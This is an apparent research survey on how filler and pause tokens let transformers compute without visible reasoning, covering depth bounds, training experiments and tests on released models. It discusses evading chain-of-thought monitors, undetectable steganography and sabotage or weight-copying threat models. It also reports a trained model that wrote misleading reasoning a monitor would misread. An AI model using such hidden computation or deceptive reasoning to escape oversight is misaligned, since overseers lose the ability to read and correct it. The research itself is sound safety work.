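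Doubling works here because there are only nine places, so each can have its own position. Repeated squaring modulo a 600-digit number has up to 10⁶⁰⁰ possible intermediate results, far too many for a table. Cryptographers assume that, for suitably chosen numbers, no method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another. That assumption does not cover the version Li and colleagues trained on, which used primes below 1,000. The amount of hidden reasoning that padding allows therefore depends on whether a problem has a parallel shortcut, and the number of steps a person would take does not show whether one exists.

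### Why the limits say little about a 60-layer model

Under standard conjectures, the TC0 limit implies that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot follow pointers through a long enough chain. The limit does not give the length at which the model fails. Doubling takes ten rounds for a chain of about 1,000 pointers and 20 rounds for a million, so a model with 60 layers could handle a million pointers even if each round took three layers.

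Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols, and that 80 layers are enough for 440,000. These figures imply that the string length doubles with every four layers, reaching about 19,000 symbols at 62 layers. For graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path joins two points, they calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

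The connectivity figures count only layers, but according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, the construction also needs cubic padding, which is at least two million blank tokens for 128 points. A real model would run out of positions long before it ran out of layers. The regular-language construction needs no such padding, so its figures are a better guide to what depth alone allows.

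Both sets of figures assume the best possible weights. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on hard regular languages, the depth needed grew with the logarithm of the input length, as their theory predicts. Connectivity is harder to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers learn a general algorithm only from the right data, and cites evidence that training gets harder as graphs get larger. So a 60-layer model may fail on a long chain because it never learned the shortcut, even though it has enough layers for one.

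### Padding combined with looping

A designer can also let depth grow with the input by looping, another name for recurrent depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that, with polynomial padding and on the order of (log n)ᵈ loops, transformers recognise exactly the class TCᵈ, for any whole number d of at least 1. TCᵈ circuits have the same gates as TC0 circuits and are also polynomial in size, but their depth may grow as (log n)ᵈ. For an input of 1,024 tokens, (log n)ᵈ is 10 when d is 1 and 100 when d is 2. The transformer gains width from padding and depth from looping without any added parameters.

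The proof first shows that a padded transformer can convert any problem in NL into a question about graph connectivity using a fixed number of layers. Looped layers then answer that question by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths they have checked, much as in the pointer example. Since the model can solve everything in NL, it can also carry out harder conversions, which turn any problem in TCᵈ into the evaluation of a circuit. The looped layers evaluate that circuit level by level.

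Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that P contains problems outside NC. If so, a polynomial-length chain of thought is still more powerful than padding with this amount of looping. Unlike a chain of thought, looping adds depth without producing text for a monitor to read, which is why recurrent-depth models matter for oversight.

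### The argument that long reasoning must be visible

Korbak and colleagues base a safety argument on the limited depth of ordinary transformers. They expect that an AI system able to cause severe harm would rely on sophisticated planning, which requires working memory. In a transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to store its intermediate results in the written text. Models also learn from their training data to use words much as people do, so people can usually understand the text. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

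The claim about long chains follows from the transformer's architecture and needs no conjecture. It is harder to extend the claim to difficult tasks, because a task that seems to need many steps may have a shortcut. For example, a person follows eight pointers in eight steps, but a network can do it in three rounds. We can be sure that a task forces a model to write out its steps only if we know that the task has no shortcut or that the model has not learned one. Claims that no shortcut exists generally depend on conjectures, and further training could teach a model a shortcut it lacks. Filler somewhat weakens this part of the argument because it supplies positions where a shortcut could run, although it opens no path from later layers back to earlier ones.

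Severe harm may not always take long reasoning either, though Korbak and colleagues treat this as an open question. They think a model probably needs long reasoning to commit sabotage or copy its own weights to another computer, because both require planning ahead and avoiding detection. But they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Sheffield and colleagues argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop one of them and revise it step by step.

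Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the link between planning and depth with a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve this planning problem. But the result applies to the hardest cases as the problem grows, and planning a particular act of sabotage could be an easy case.

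A transformer's architecture also doesn't guarantee that people can read the information a model passes through its text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can support steganography that no monitor could detect, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually work. Readability therefore depends on how developers train their models. Korbak and colleagues are unsure how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from a tendency to do so. The limits on depth support only the part that comes from need.

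### Opaque serial depth

Korbak and colleagues do not say how long a chain can get before it must pass through text. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure for this called opaque serial depth. They treat the model's whole computation as a circuit, mark the points people can read, such as tokens, and find the longest path between them.

The length of the path depends on what counts as one operation. The allowed operations either combine two numbers, such as by adding, multiplying or taking the maximum, or apply a simple function to a single number. Adding eight numbers takes three operations in sequence, because the circuit can add them in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, and then add the last two. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the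 same function and whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this size limit, an enormous table of answers would make any network look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so they calculated upper bounds. These are their results for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum length | Increase when the sequence doubles |
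|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 20 |

The bound of 11,662 for the largest model works out to nearly 190 operations per layer. Many of these only add up long lists of products, so the bound does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of reasoning.

The last column shows the effect of filler. Most layers in Gemma 3 attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, so extra tokens don't raise their bound once the window is full. In the largest model, ten layers attend to the whole sequence, and each computes two sums over all its tokens. Doubling the number of tokens adds one operation to each sum, or 20 in total. Adding 1,000 filler tokens to a 1,000-token prompt therefore raises the bound from about 11,520 to about 11,540, or by less than 0.2 percent.

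Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically. For Gemma 3, its bounds are about 28 percent higher than those they calculated by hand. The program gave a bound of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less opaque depth than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

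The comparison is only suggestive, because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,570, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The mixture-of-experts model also had narrower vectors and was evaluated at only 512 tokens.

### A definition that works before training

A model's opaque depth depends on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering how strongly training tied the text to human language. By either criterion, heavy reinforcement learning that makes the reasoning harder to read could change a model's opaque depth, even if its architecture stays the same.

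Sheffield and colleagues, who first published their work on the Redwood Research blog in September 2026, propose a stricter version that developers can apply before they train a model. They call it NLS depth, for "Natural-Language-rooted node-Separated depth". A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Training on human-understandable material, such as text or code, first taught the model what to output there.
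- Developers have not added outputs without such an origin, such as vectors or new symbols with no human meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

They also rule out training that passes gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights, back through the tokens. They allow ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it garbles the chain of thought, so a low NLS depth does not show that anyone can read a model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability. But a company can calculate NLS depth from the model's architecture, training plan and deployment plans before deciding whether to train the model.

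Sheffield and colleagues also changed the circuits. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed limit on size applies to a single model, whereas a polynomial limit makes sense only for a family of ever larger networks. With the more powerful gates and a more economical layout, the bound on depth for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Figures from the two definitions therefore can't be compared, and they suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

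For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a sequence of S tokens, they give this approximation, with logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 60 layers, vectors of length 4,000 and 1,000 tokens, the depth comes to 60 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 4,500. Adding 1,000 filler tokens increases it by 60, or 1.3 percent. Both groups evaluate depth at a model's maximum context length, so their figures already account for any filler that fits in the context.

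Depth can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets about 12,200 of its NLS depth from a repeated normalisation step that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, because the step could not carry out dangerous reasoning. Across open models, they found that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the depth of ordinary transformers will double only every three to four years.

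The new definition still counts filler tokens as readable, since it explicitly allows padding markers. This hides no depth, because the model's computation at a dot can reach later positions only through the KV cache, which the depth calculation already includes. The definition treats "abstract" chains of thought differently. In these, a model learns to reason in new symbols with no human meaning, choosing each one based on its earlier results. Each symbol can pass on an intermediate result that a monitor cannot read, so the depth of a forward pass is multiplied by the number of symbols.

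Sheffield and colleagues also propose tracking the total amount of computation that AI models can do without passing through readable tokens. They designed this measure for groups of AI agents that exchange activations instead of text, but it also counts the computation that filler adds. Doubling a prompt's length with filler roughly doubles the computation that goes into the answer but hardly changes the depth. When filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on step-by-step arithmetic, both measures of depth would have risen slightly at most. A depth figure can put an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain of steps, but it doesn't measure how well a model uses the extra width.

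## Experiments that train models to use filler tokens

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but the model still has to learn them by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Pfau and colleagues began this line of experiments in 2024 with two artificial problems that they expected filler tokens to help with.

### Searching for three inputs that sum to zero

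In this version of 3SUM, each input is a short group of digits. The model must decide whether any three different inputs add up to zero modulo 10 in every digit position, meaning that only the last digit of each sum counts. For the inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, the answer is "True" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

Instead of trying every triple, a model can add up every pair and then look for the input that would complete it:

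| Pair | Sum | Input needed to reach 00 | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A and C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A and D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B and C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

No row depends on any other, so a model can assign each pair to a different dot. It can add up the pair at each dot in one layer and search for the missing input in the next. At the answer position, it can then check whether the search succeeded at any dot.

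Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model (34 million parameters, four layers) from scratch on ten million problems. Half of the training sequences had dots between the problem and the answer, and the other half had the pair sums written out as a chain of thought. They trained other models to answer immediately, giving these 25 passes through the data instead of five so that too little training would not explain a poor result. With six inputs of three digits each, models could learn the task with or without filler. With 12 inputs, accuracy was 100 percent with filler and 66 percent without it, and they describe the lower figure as near random.

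The number of digits also mattered. With eight inputs, filler helped only when each input had six digits, while with ten inputs three digits were enough. Since even this small model could solve the easier cases without filler, the researchers expected integer addition to be too simple to show a benefit in large models. Released models have since done better on multi-step arithmetic with filler.

In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count how many pairs of inputs sum to zero, but it sees the inputs only after every digit has been shifted. There are ten possible sets of shifts, and only the last token of the question identifies which was used. The causal mask prevents the input positions from attending to that token, so the model cannot start matching pairs at those positions. The filler repeats the shifted inputs with dots between them. In the best of five runs, accuracy was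 95.1 percent with a chain of thought, 93.6 percent with filler and 78.7 percent with neither. Always giving the most common answer would score 63 percent.

Filler therefore provided about 90 percent of the benefit of written reasoning, though results varied a lot between runs. This filler adds no new information, but it repeats each input at a position where the model can access the shift, so the 3SUM result is better evidence about blank filler such as dots.

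### Checking that the model works at the dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots held relevant computation, using a model trained on problems with 14 three-digit inputs and 184 dots. They froze everything except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from only some of the dots. Accuracy rose steadily as more dots became available, reaching 98 percent with 60 percent of them. Fourteen inputs form 91 pairs, so an efficient method should need only about half of the 184 dots.

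The retrained layer might have done some of the computation itself, so a control experiment repeated the procedure with a filler-trained model on ten one-digit inputs, a task that a model can solve without filler. On this task, 2 percent of the dots were enough for 100 percent accuracy. The steady rise in accuracy on the harder task therefore reflects what the frozen layers had computed at the dots.

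### Why the demonstrations had to be parallel

The model learned to use dots only because half of its training examples included the written-out pair sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler sequences alone, with 14 inputs, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent from all three random starting points, the same as for models that answered immediately.

They also tried replacing the pair sums with reasoning closer to what a person might do. For example, with A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the chain of thought first looks for triples whose first digits sum to zero modulo 10, then checks the second digits of only those triples. A, B and C pass the first check, but their second digits sum to 2. B, C and D pass both, so the answer is "True". A model trained on a mixture of these demonstrations and filler sequences has to answer the filler problems without the written checks.

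In eight of nine runs, models trained to use filler tokens did no better with filler than models that answered immediately. The model in the ninth run, which had ten inputs, scored over 95 percent, but it scored 93.0 percent with only a tenth of the filler dots, so it hardly used them.

The amount and detail of the training feedback seem to explain these results. With filler alone, the only feedback about a problem is whether the final answer should be "True" or "False", with no indication of which of the 184 dots should compute what. Written pair sums add 91 labelled intermediate results for 14 inputs, which is what Pfau and colleagues mean by dense supervision.

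The step-by-step demonstrations also label intermediate results, but dots cannot replace these because they depend on one another. The sum of B and C depends only on the question, so a model that has learned to compute it at a certain position can still compute it there when the earlier tokens are dots.

### Learning parity with hints

London and Kanade had the same difficulty when they trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads to compute the parity of inputs 20 to 300 bits long. With feedback on only the final answer, no model beat chance at any length, with or without pause tokens.

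They therefore added labels, which they call hints, for intermediate results. Each n-bit string is followed by n pause tokens. The label at pause token j is the output of gate j in the first layer of the threshold circuit for parity, so each label depends on the whole string.

A model with a causal mask and no pause tokens can't use these threshold hints, because only its last position has access to the whole string. London and Kanade instead trained it with the running parity, which is 1, 1, 0 and 1 for the string 1011. Its accuracy fell to chance by a string length of 100 bits. In a control model without the causal mask, every input position had access to the whole string and could learn the threshold hints. The control was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the masked model with pause tokens did better still.

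The control suggests that much of the benefit comes from positions that can attend to the entire input. London and Kanade propose that the remaining gain over the unmasked model may come from positions that do not also have to represent an input bit. The comparison with the masked model is harder to interpret, because that model both lacked pause tokens and received hints that are harder to learn in two layers.

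### Pause tokens in pretraining

Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which has no labels for hidden intermediate results. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested whether such text could teach a model to use extra positions. Their paper, *Think Before You Speak*, also contains the early theorem about pairwise operations.

The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. For the pause versions, they inserted a special pause token at a random 10 percent of positions. They excluded predictions from training wherever the next token was a pause, so the models never had to learn to write one. During fine-tuning, the further training on each task, and again at test time, they put 10 or 50 pause tokens between the question and the answer.

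To see which stage mattered, they tried pauses in pretraining, in fine-tuning, in both and in neither. These are the results for the larger model, averaged over five fine-tuning runs and using the better of 10 and 50 pauses:

| Task | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
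| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (recalling facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8k (school maths problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

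With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks, with large gains only on SQuAD and CommonSenseQA. Accuracy on GSM8k, the only task that tests mathematical reasoning, rose by one point, and the two scores being compared vary by 0.5 and 0.9 points between runs. With 50 pauses instead of 10, GSM8k accuracy fell back to 7.7 percent. The smaller model improved on six tasks, but its SQuAD score did not rise.

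Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller and less reliable gains. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining makes a model "quick", so it makes little use of a delay added later. Adding dots at test time did not help a model that had never trained with pauses.

Pretraining with pauses gives the model feedback on every ordinary word after a pause, unlike the filler-only training on 3SUM. Some of those words may be easier to predict with extra computation, which could teach the model to use the pauses even though the pauses have no labels. This feedback is a weaker signal than written pair sums, which may be why pretraining took 200 billion tokens.

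### Later work on pause tokens

Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind group that included one of the original researchers, got gains from fine-tuning alone in *Catch Your Breath*. They put up to three pauses after every token instead of scattering them at random, and made the first, second and third pauses distinct from one another.

Their method lets the model delay its prediction by outputting "don't know". Suppose the model has a 0.2 probability of predicting the right word immediately and a 0.7 probability after a pause, and it outputs "don't know" with probability 0.8. Its overall probability of being right is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. Training raises this overall probability, so the model learns to pause when pausing improves its prediction.

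Gemma3-4B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.67 after fine-tuning without pauses. With three pauses per token, it was 10.36 after ordinary pause training and 10.13 after training with the new method. Repeat runs differed by less than 0.01. These improvements of about 3 and 5 percent show that an ordinary pretrained model can learn to use pauses. However, they are improvements in general text prediction and do not show that the model carries out long hidden reasoning.

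Other projects build the extra positions into the model, so they do not appear in the text. *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025) describes pretraining a 550-million-parameter model with repeated tokens. Five repeats cut the loss by nearly 0.06, from 2.78, and raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) extends a similar idea to a 617-billion-parameter model through continued pretraining. The model receives several parallel copies of each token and processes them all in one forward pass. A monitor could not spot this computation by looking for filler dots in the text, but the developer would know about it from the model's design.

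Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses also change what a model learns from the ordinary tokens around them. A gain from pause training therefore does not have to come from extra computation at test time. The researchers trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. With a pause after every token in the second stage, the model learned the new sequences equally well but forgot far less of the old ones. Its loss on the old sequences rose to about 1.5, compared with about 6 without pauses.

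They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with the same number of pauses in different places. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, pauses between the question and the answer lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points on maths and raised it by 1.4 on code. Pauses at the boundaries between reasoning steps added 2.5 points on each, as long as the model was not trained to predict the pauses. Most of the maths gain comes from four more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, so the advantage on maths is uncertain.

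This explanation probably does not account for most of the gains Goyal and colleagues found. Their models trained with pauses only in pretraining clearly improved on just two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA. Models trained with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning did much worse without pauses at test time, though the unfamiliar format may have caused part of that drop.

### Training Qwen3-235B with filler

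Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to strengthen the use of filler in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which benefits from it only in some settings. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. Qwen3-235B wrote some filler and then an answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusted only the probabilities of the answer tokens, so it didn't directly reward any choice of filler. But the answer depends on activations at the filler positions, so training could still change what the model computed there. The prompt told the model it could "reason in an encoded manner" through its choice and order of filler tokens.

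On four-digit multiplication, the model strongly favoured NATO alphabet words, colours and fruits as filler after about 30 training steps. On multi-step arithmetic, its preferences were still changing late in training. These choices hardly improved its answers. On multiplication, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was only 1.07 percentage points higher than without filler, and accuracy on a single attempt barely rose. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers internally, but more varied outputs would explain the result equally well.

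In a 114-step training run on multiplication, accuracy with no filler and no worked examples rose from 42.0 to 66.5 percent. The model had become better at multiplying, with or without filler. On 10,000 test problems, it scored 73.19 percent without filler, 73.62 percent with random numbers supplied as filler and 73.30 percent with random numbers it wrote itself. Neither score with filler differs significantly from the score without it. NATO words had raised the original model's accuracy by 2.9 points but lowered the trained model's by 1.7, so a preference for certain tokens is not good evidence that they help.

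A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model gets better at using filler or at multiplication in general. Better multiplication was evidently easier to learn here. The result covers one model and simple synthetic tasks, so longer training or harder problems could have a different effect.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs, failed as well. The examples came from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler, and consisted of a count or dots followed by an answer. Baherwani and colleagues tried training on the whole output or only the answer, and on all problems or only those that Opus had solved. Qwen learned to reproduce the filler, but its accuracy improved equally with and without it. Opus's useful computation took place in its activations, and copying a count from 1 to 100 does not reproduce that computation.

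They also tested whether a model could write about one problem while working on another. Qwen received two school maths problems in one prompt, and its reward depended on its answer to the second. A GPT-4o monitor penalised any work on the second problem in the reasoning about the first. Qwen reached 96.5 percent accuracy on the second problem, but its reasoning about the first had become empty text. Deleting that text lowered accuracy to 94.4 percent, and replacing it with a single random token restored the original accuracy. The model needed something in that position as a cue and had hidden no calculation there.

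Training with a different reward did teach Qwen to write misleading reasoning. The reward was for correct answers that the original Qwen could not work out from the same reasoning. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and continue to a wrong conclusion that it did not use in its final answer. This use of tokens is semantic because the answer was in the text, but a monitor that relied on the conclusion would have been wrong.

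### A proof that training can absorb written steps

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under special conditions, gradient descent can teach a transformer to use padding on one task. The task is a harder form of parity in which only k of the n input bits count and the model has to discover which ones. Earlier theory shows that when k grows in proportion to n, gradient-based training with a polynomial number of examples cannot learn this task to any useful accuracy without labels for intermediate results.

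The chain of thought combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. With 16 relevant bits there are eight results at the first level, then four, then two, and then the answer. Training removes these written results one level at a time:

1. The model learns with all the results written out.
2. Blank padding replaces the eight results at the first level, so the model has to compute them internally before it can produce the next four.
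3. Padding replaces those four as well.
4. Padding replaces the next two, and the model must produce the answer from the input bits alone.

Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples in log₂ k stages, each of which trains one more layer. The usual method, which removes written steps one token at a time, takes k − 1 stages. In their experiment with 30 input bits, 16 of them relevant, the error jumped each time padding replaced a level and then quickly fell. The final four-layer model was right on every validation problem. At each level, its attention focused on the two earlier results it had to combine.

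The proof depends on a simplified transformer that already contains much of the solution's structure. Fixed gates determine which positions each layer updates, a special mask lets each result depend only on lower levels, and training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers. The model has to learn which bits and results to combine, but not how to organise the computation. The theorem therefore shows that removing written steps can teach a model to use padding, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen in an ordinary language model.

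### The signal that training would have to supply

The models that succeeded on 3SUM and both forms of parity relied on labels for intermediate results that many positions could compute in parallel. These labels do not have to be on the filler tokens. The 3SUM models learned from sums written out in other training examples, and the models in the proof learned from steps that were later removed.

*SPOT* (2026) describes another way to provide such a signal. The method replaces parts of a written chain of thought with pause tokens and trains the activations at each pause to match those of the reasoning it replaced. This gives each pause a detailed target, even though the model is never trained to predict the pause token itself.

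Pfau and colleagues expected language models to learn to use filler from ordinary training if natural language often poses problems that can be solved in parallel and also demonstrates parallel solutions. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. By 2026, Brauer and colleagues had found gains in open models that had received no special training. Ordinary training can evidently teach some use of filler, but these experiments do not show which part of the training is responsible.

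Training methods that remove a model's written steps but preserve their results are riskier for a developer who wants reasoning to stay visible. Shortening the model's reasoning in stages could do this unintentionally, especially if the steps can run in parallel. Rewarding correct answers after filler gives a much less specific training signal. With Qwen3-235B, it improved the model's arithmetic without making it depend on the filler.

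## Tests of filler tokens on released models

Researchers who tested filler tokens on commercial models in 2023 found almost no benefit. Some later models do benefit, even though nobody trained them to use filler, as far as anyone outside the companies knows.

### The null results of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps a model only because the extra tokens give it more computation. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, then replaced the reasoning with "..." tokens, increasing the number in steps of five up to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any task. On some, such as TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, it fell slightly with long filler, perhaps because the training data contained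 few long runs of dots.

Most of these tasks left little room for filler tokens to improve accuracy. Written reasoning added less than five points on six of them and lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, is the most informative case because written reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28 to 43 percent, while dots did not improve it.

At Redwood Research, Sachan (2023) tested more models in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*. The prompt gave three worked examples and told the model to write the filler itself, by counting or reciting the alphabet, before it answered. One task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, suits parallel work. For 128 and 352, each filler position could try a different divisor, and a later layer could pick the largest that divides both, which is 32. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler, and they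 often got the filler wrong, for example by skipping a number while counting to 20. Across 13 harder reasoning tasks, filler did not make the GPT-3 models assign more probability to the right answer.

GPT-4 was an exception, gaining about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the gain survived a change of prompt. It did not improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and common divisors were too noisy to show a trend. One reader suggested that the odd text pushed GPT-4 away from bad habits learned in later training, or sent the problem to a more capable part of the network. Sachan doubted both ideas, partly because GPT-3.5 and Claude had gone through similar training and showed no such effect. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that commercial models do not benefit from filler on common benchmarks. GPT-4 also did not gain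 on either dataset in the next large test, and its GSM8K result remains unexplained.

### Gains on maths problems in newer models

That test came in December 2025, when Greenblatt tried filler on 17 models with two sets of problems (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). The first set is computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2,034.

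The second set has 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two-thirds of them from American middle-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Opus 4.5, answering immediately, got 80 to 90 percent of their problems right regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

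Each prompt contained ten worked examples in the same format as the test problem, an instruction to reply with only a number, and a note that a count would follow the problem to give the model extra space. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning.

Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2 to 51.0 percent on the competition problems with a count to 300 as filler, and from 46.8 to 58.7 percent on the arithmetic with a count to 100. Each model attempted the same problems with and without filler, so even modest differences can be distinguished from chance. The p-value for the smaller gain is about 4 in 10 million.

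Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding a count. Five copies raised Opus 4.5 to 51.2 percent on the competition problems, and ten copies raised it to 59.8 percent on the arithmetic, about the same as filler. Repeats helped some other models more than filler did. On arithmetic, repeats raised GPT-5.2 from 25.0 to 33.3 percent, while a count raised it only to 26.2 percent, a difference that could be chance. A repeated problem isn't strictly filler, because it changes with the question. It also gets around the causal mask, since even the first words of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

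The earliest model to benefit was Opus 3, from 2024, which rose from 19.2 to 21.9 percent on the competition problems with repeats. There is no filler data for it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and three of Anthropic's small Haiku models had no significant gain from filler on either set. Weaker models were less likely to benefit, but GPT-5.1 had about the same baseline on the competition problems as Sonnet 3.5, which gained five points from repeats.

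Filler helps much less than written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap. The results also do not show that filler helps with anything other than calculation. It raised scores on word problems, but Greenblatt points out that arithmetic may have limited the models there too.

### Chains of two and three facts

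A second set of tests used questions that depend mainly on recall. One example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) is which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, use that number to find radon, and give "radon" as its first word. This is a two-hop question because the second lookup depends on the first.

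Adding a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Opus 4 rose from 17 to 31 percent on two-hop questions, but only from 5 to 7 percent on three-hop questions. The questions were designed so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent, so Opus 4 could barely answer three-hop questions. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

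The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, limited replies to 20 tokens and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The model may still have sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that this had greatly inflated the results.

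When the prompt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop and repeated the problem and tables, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. Failure on four-hop questions without tables therefore doesn't mean that four dependent steps are too many for the model's layers. Recalling obscure facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Filler may help with recall by letting several positions work on the same lookup, but these tests measured only the answers, so they don't show whether it works this way.

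### Replications on more models

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on nested arithmetic modelled on Greenblatt's. They again used ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did better with filler on both tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash showed a clear gain only on nested arithmetic. None of the seven open models improved significantly on nested arithmetic, but four gained three to seven points on multiplication.

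The same month, Brauer and colleagues reported larger gains in open models on different tasks. Besides solving the systems of equations described earlier, the models had to add a given number to a known numerical fact, add two atomic numbers, or give a particular letter in the name of a city or element. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, gained on all the tasks they gave it. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, was trained to reason in writing, and it also gained on all its tasks when they suppressed that reasoning. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

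A small net gain can result from many answers changing in both directions. With 50 dots, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums of two atomic numbers rose only from 21.1 to 24.1 percent. In a comparison with counting filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, so many must also have changed from right to wrong.

These are some of the main results, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Change | Source |
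|---|---|---|---|---|---|
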